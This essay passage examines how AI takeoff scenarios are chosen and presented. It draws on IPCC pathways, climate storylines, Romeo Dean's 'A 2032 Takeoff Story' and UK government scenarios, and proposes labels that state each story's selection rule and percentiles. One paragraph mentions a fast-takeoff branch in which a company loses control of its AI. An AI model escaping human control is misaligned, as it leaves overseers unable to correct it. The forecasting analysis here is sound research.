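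In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew on a database of more than a thousand pathways detailed enough to estimate their warming. It highlighted five illustrative mitigation pathways, each built around a different strategy, such as relying on renewable energy, keeping energy demand low, or removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC warned against treating the database as a statistical sample. Research teams had contributed whatever studies they had done, so a strategy that appears in many pathways may be popular with modellers rather than likely.

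Theodore Shepherd and colleagues went further in *Storylines* (2018), a paper about the physical side of climate change. They define a storyline as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events or plausible future ones. They ask what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, but don't assign the storyline a probability. Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd had used the approach in 2017 to describe changes in Europe's winter climate. They built four storylines from two uncertain influences, the amount of extra warming high above the tropics and the response of the winds around the Arctic. Each storyline shows how European rain and wind would change under one combination of the two influences.

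A takeoff modeller could copy this. One influence might be whether better research taste keeps progress accelerating, and the other whether new computing power arrives quickly or slowly. The four combinations would give four stories with different causes, and labelling them by those causes would be more informative than calling them "fast", "medium" and "slow". Publishing the neighbouring runs alongside each story, as with the marker scenarios, would show readers which events depend on the particular run.

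Physical consistency is a less useful criterion for takeoff runs than for climate storylines. A climate storyline has to follow laws that scientists have tested for centuries, such as the conservation of energy, while a takeoff run only has to follow equations that a few researchers chose. A run can therefore be consistent with its model and still be impossible. The models also change considerably, and better modelling alone moved the AI Futures Project's median coding date by years.

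The case for omitting probabilities is also weaker for takeoff than for climate. Emissions depend heavily on what governments choose to do, and researchers often don't assign probabilities to these choices so that governments can compare them. A takeoff ensemble mostly varies technical quantities, such as how quickly research gets harder, and its modellers have already assigned probabilities to the values. Omitting those probabilities would hide a judgment that readers could otherwise question. The climate approach fits better for a treaty or a pause, and a writer can present separate stories with and without that event.

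Climate science also shows that careful selection doesn't prevent misreading. Researchers included the RCP8.5 pathway to explore very high emissions. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that scientists and the media had widely presented it as "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. It was misread in the same way as the year in AI 2027's title, even though it was one of a set of four pathways.

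### A slower companion to AI 2027

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027, published *A 2032 Takeoff Story* in November 2025. He wrote it over three Sundays and called it his "mainline" scenario. In the story, coding automation comes much later than in AI 2027, and the plot then splits into a fast and a slow takeoff.

| Story | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | March 2027 | December 2027 | 9 months |
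| Dean's fast branch | January 2033 | Summer 2033 | about 8 months |
| Dean's slow branch | January 2033 | June 2035 | 29 months |

Dean's summary puts the superhuman coder (SC) in 2032, but the story puts it in January 2033. In the fast branch, AIs take over all AI research a month later, then help invent algorithms that learn from about a thousand times less data. In the slow branch, AIs learn on the job from the people who use them. Their research taste improves gradually, and they don't match the best human researchers until late 2034. His summary gives about 18 months as the default time from the SC to superintelligence in this branch, but superintelligence takes longer to arrive, partly because the United States and China sabotage each other's projects.

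The three histories together show more of the joint distribution than any one does alone. The later date has a longer takeoff on average, but its fast branch is about as fast as AI 2027, so readers can see that a late milestone doesn't rule out a quick takeoff. Readers can't tell how likely each history is, because Dean didn't draw them from an ensemble or give them weights.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* recommends that writers who want to branch use the 30th and 70th percentiles of the time it takes to automate AI research fully. This gives two fairly ordinary worlds, but 60% of possible takeoffs fall outside the range between them. In the toy ensemble, the same percentiles for a milestone at year 4 would give takeoffs of about 8 and 18 months, while the middle 80% of takeoffs run from 4 to 33 months.

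In the fast branch, an American company wins the race but loses control of its AI, while in the slow branch China wins and keeps control. A reader could easily conclude that China is better at making AI safe, which Dean explicitly denies. He argues that a fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, and leaves less time to learn how to control AI. A slow one gives China time to use its advantage in robots and manufacturing, and gives everyone more time for safety research.

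His reasoning is plausible, but two stories can't show how strong these links are. The reader never sees a fast takeoff that China wins or a slow one that ends badly. Even a one-sentence account of each missing combination, with a rough probability, would make the set less misleading.

Dean does label one part of the story unusually well. After talking to experts, he noted in the text that China's progress in making advanced chips had gone from about his 50th percentile to about his 30th. Readers can see that he now considers that part optimistic for China, and he didn't have to rewrite it.

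### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science chose its scenarios for 2030 without simulating an ensemble. For the 2023 set, it worked with more than 70 experts to identify five major uncertainties, including AI capability, safety and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

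The June 2026 update has six uncertainties, because it separates job losses from AI adoption, and it scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios, continues in two, and takes off in the last. In that scenario, "Take-Off", the leading AIs outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards.

The proportions do not measure likelihood, which the Government Office for Science placed outside the scope of its work. A reader who treats the five scenarios as equally likely would infer a 40% chance that progress slows and a 20% chance of takeoff.

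As in Dean's story, several things change at once. "Take-Off" combines the most capable AI with poor security and little international cooperation, and the set includes no scenario in which AI takes off and countries cooperate. Grouping these features may be reasonable for stress-testing policies, since civil servants need to know whether a plan would still work in a bad outcome, but it doesn't show that a rapid takeoff would prevent cooperation.

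The Centre for Future Generations was more explicit about such gaps. It posed nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers, then discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest by judgment. It left out worlds where powerful AI models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its stated reason was that misuse matters more for policy, not that such worlds are unlikely. Its *The future of AI* presents the resulting five scenarios and describes them as plausible, diverse and thought-provoking starting points.

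By combining outcomes by hand, a writer can include events that a takeoff model omits, such as a public backlash or a war over chips, but can't show how often the combinations would occur. A writer with an ensemble could use clustering or percentiles to choose the technical histories, then add political events by hand.

### A label for each story

A short label can tell readers how a history relates to the forecast behind it. It should state:

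- **The selection rule.** Say whether the story is a random draw, a cluster representative, a run at a chosen percentile or the writer's own invention. In a set, give each story's weight or say that it has none.
- **The percentile of each main date.** Name the milestone, the forecast and the date of that forecast.
- **The percentile of the takeoff length.** Compare it with runs that have a similar coding date, and give the percentile among all runs as well.
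- **The conditions imposed.** These include a required arrival date, an assumption that governments don't intervene, and any runs removed because they never reach a milestone.
- **The hand edits.** List the dates, speeds and events that the writer changed or added after choosing the run.

For the earliest run in the three-run toy set, the label might read:

> We chose this run because its coding milestone arrives at the 10th percentile of our forecast, after 1.4 years, and its takeoff is the median length for that date. The takeoff lasts 5.6 months, which is at the 22nd percentile among all runs. Superintelligence arrives after 1.9 years, at about the 9th percentile. The run has a weight of 30% in a set of three. The forecast assumes no government intervention. We added the political events by hand and changed none of the dates.

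The 30% is the share of the forecast that the run represents, not the chance that events will follow the story. A writer should say so wherever the weight appears, since a reader who sees "30%" beside a detailed history could easily confuse the two.
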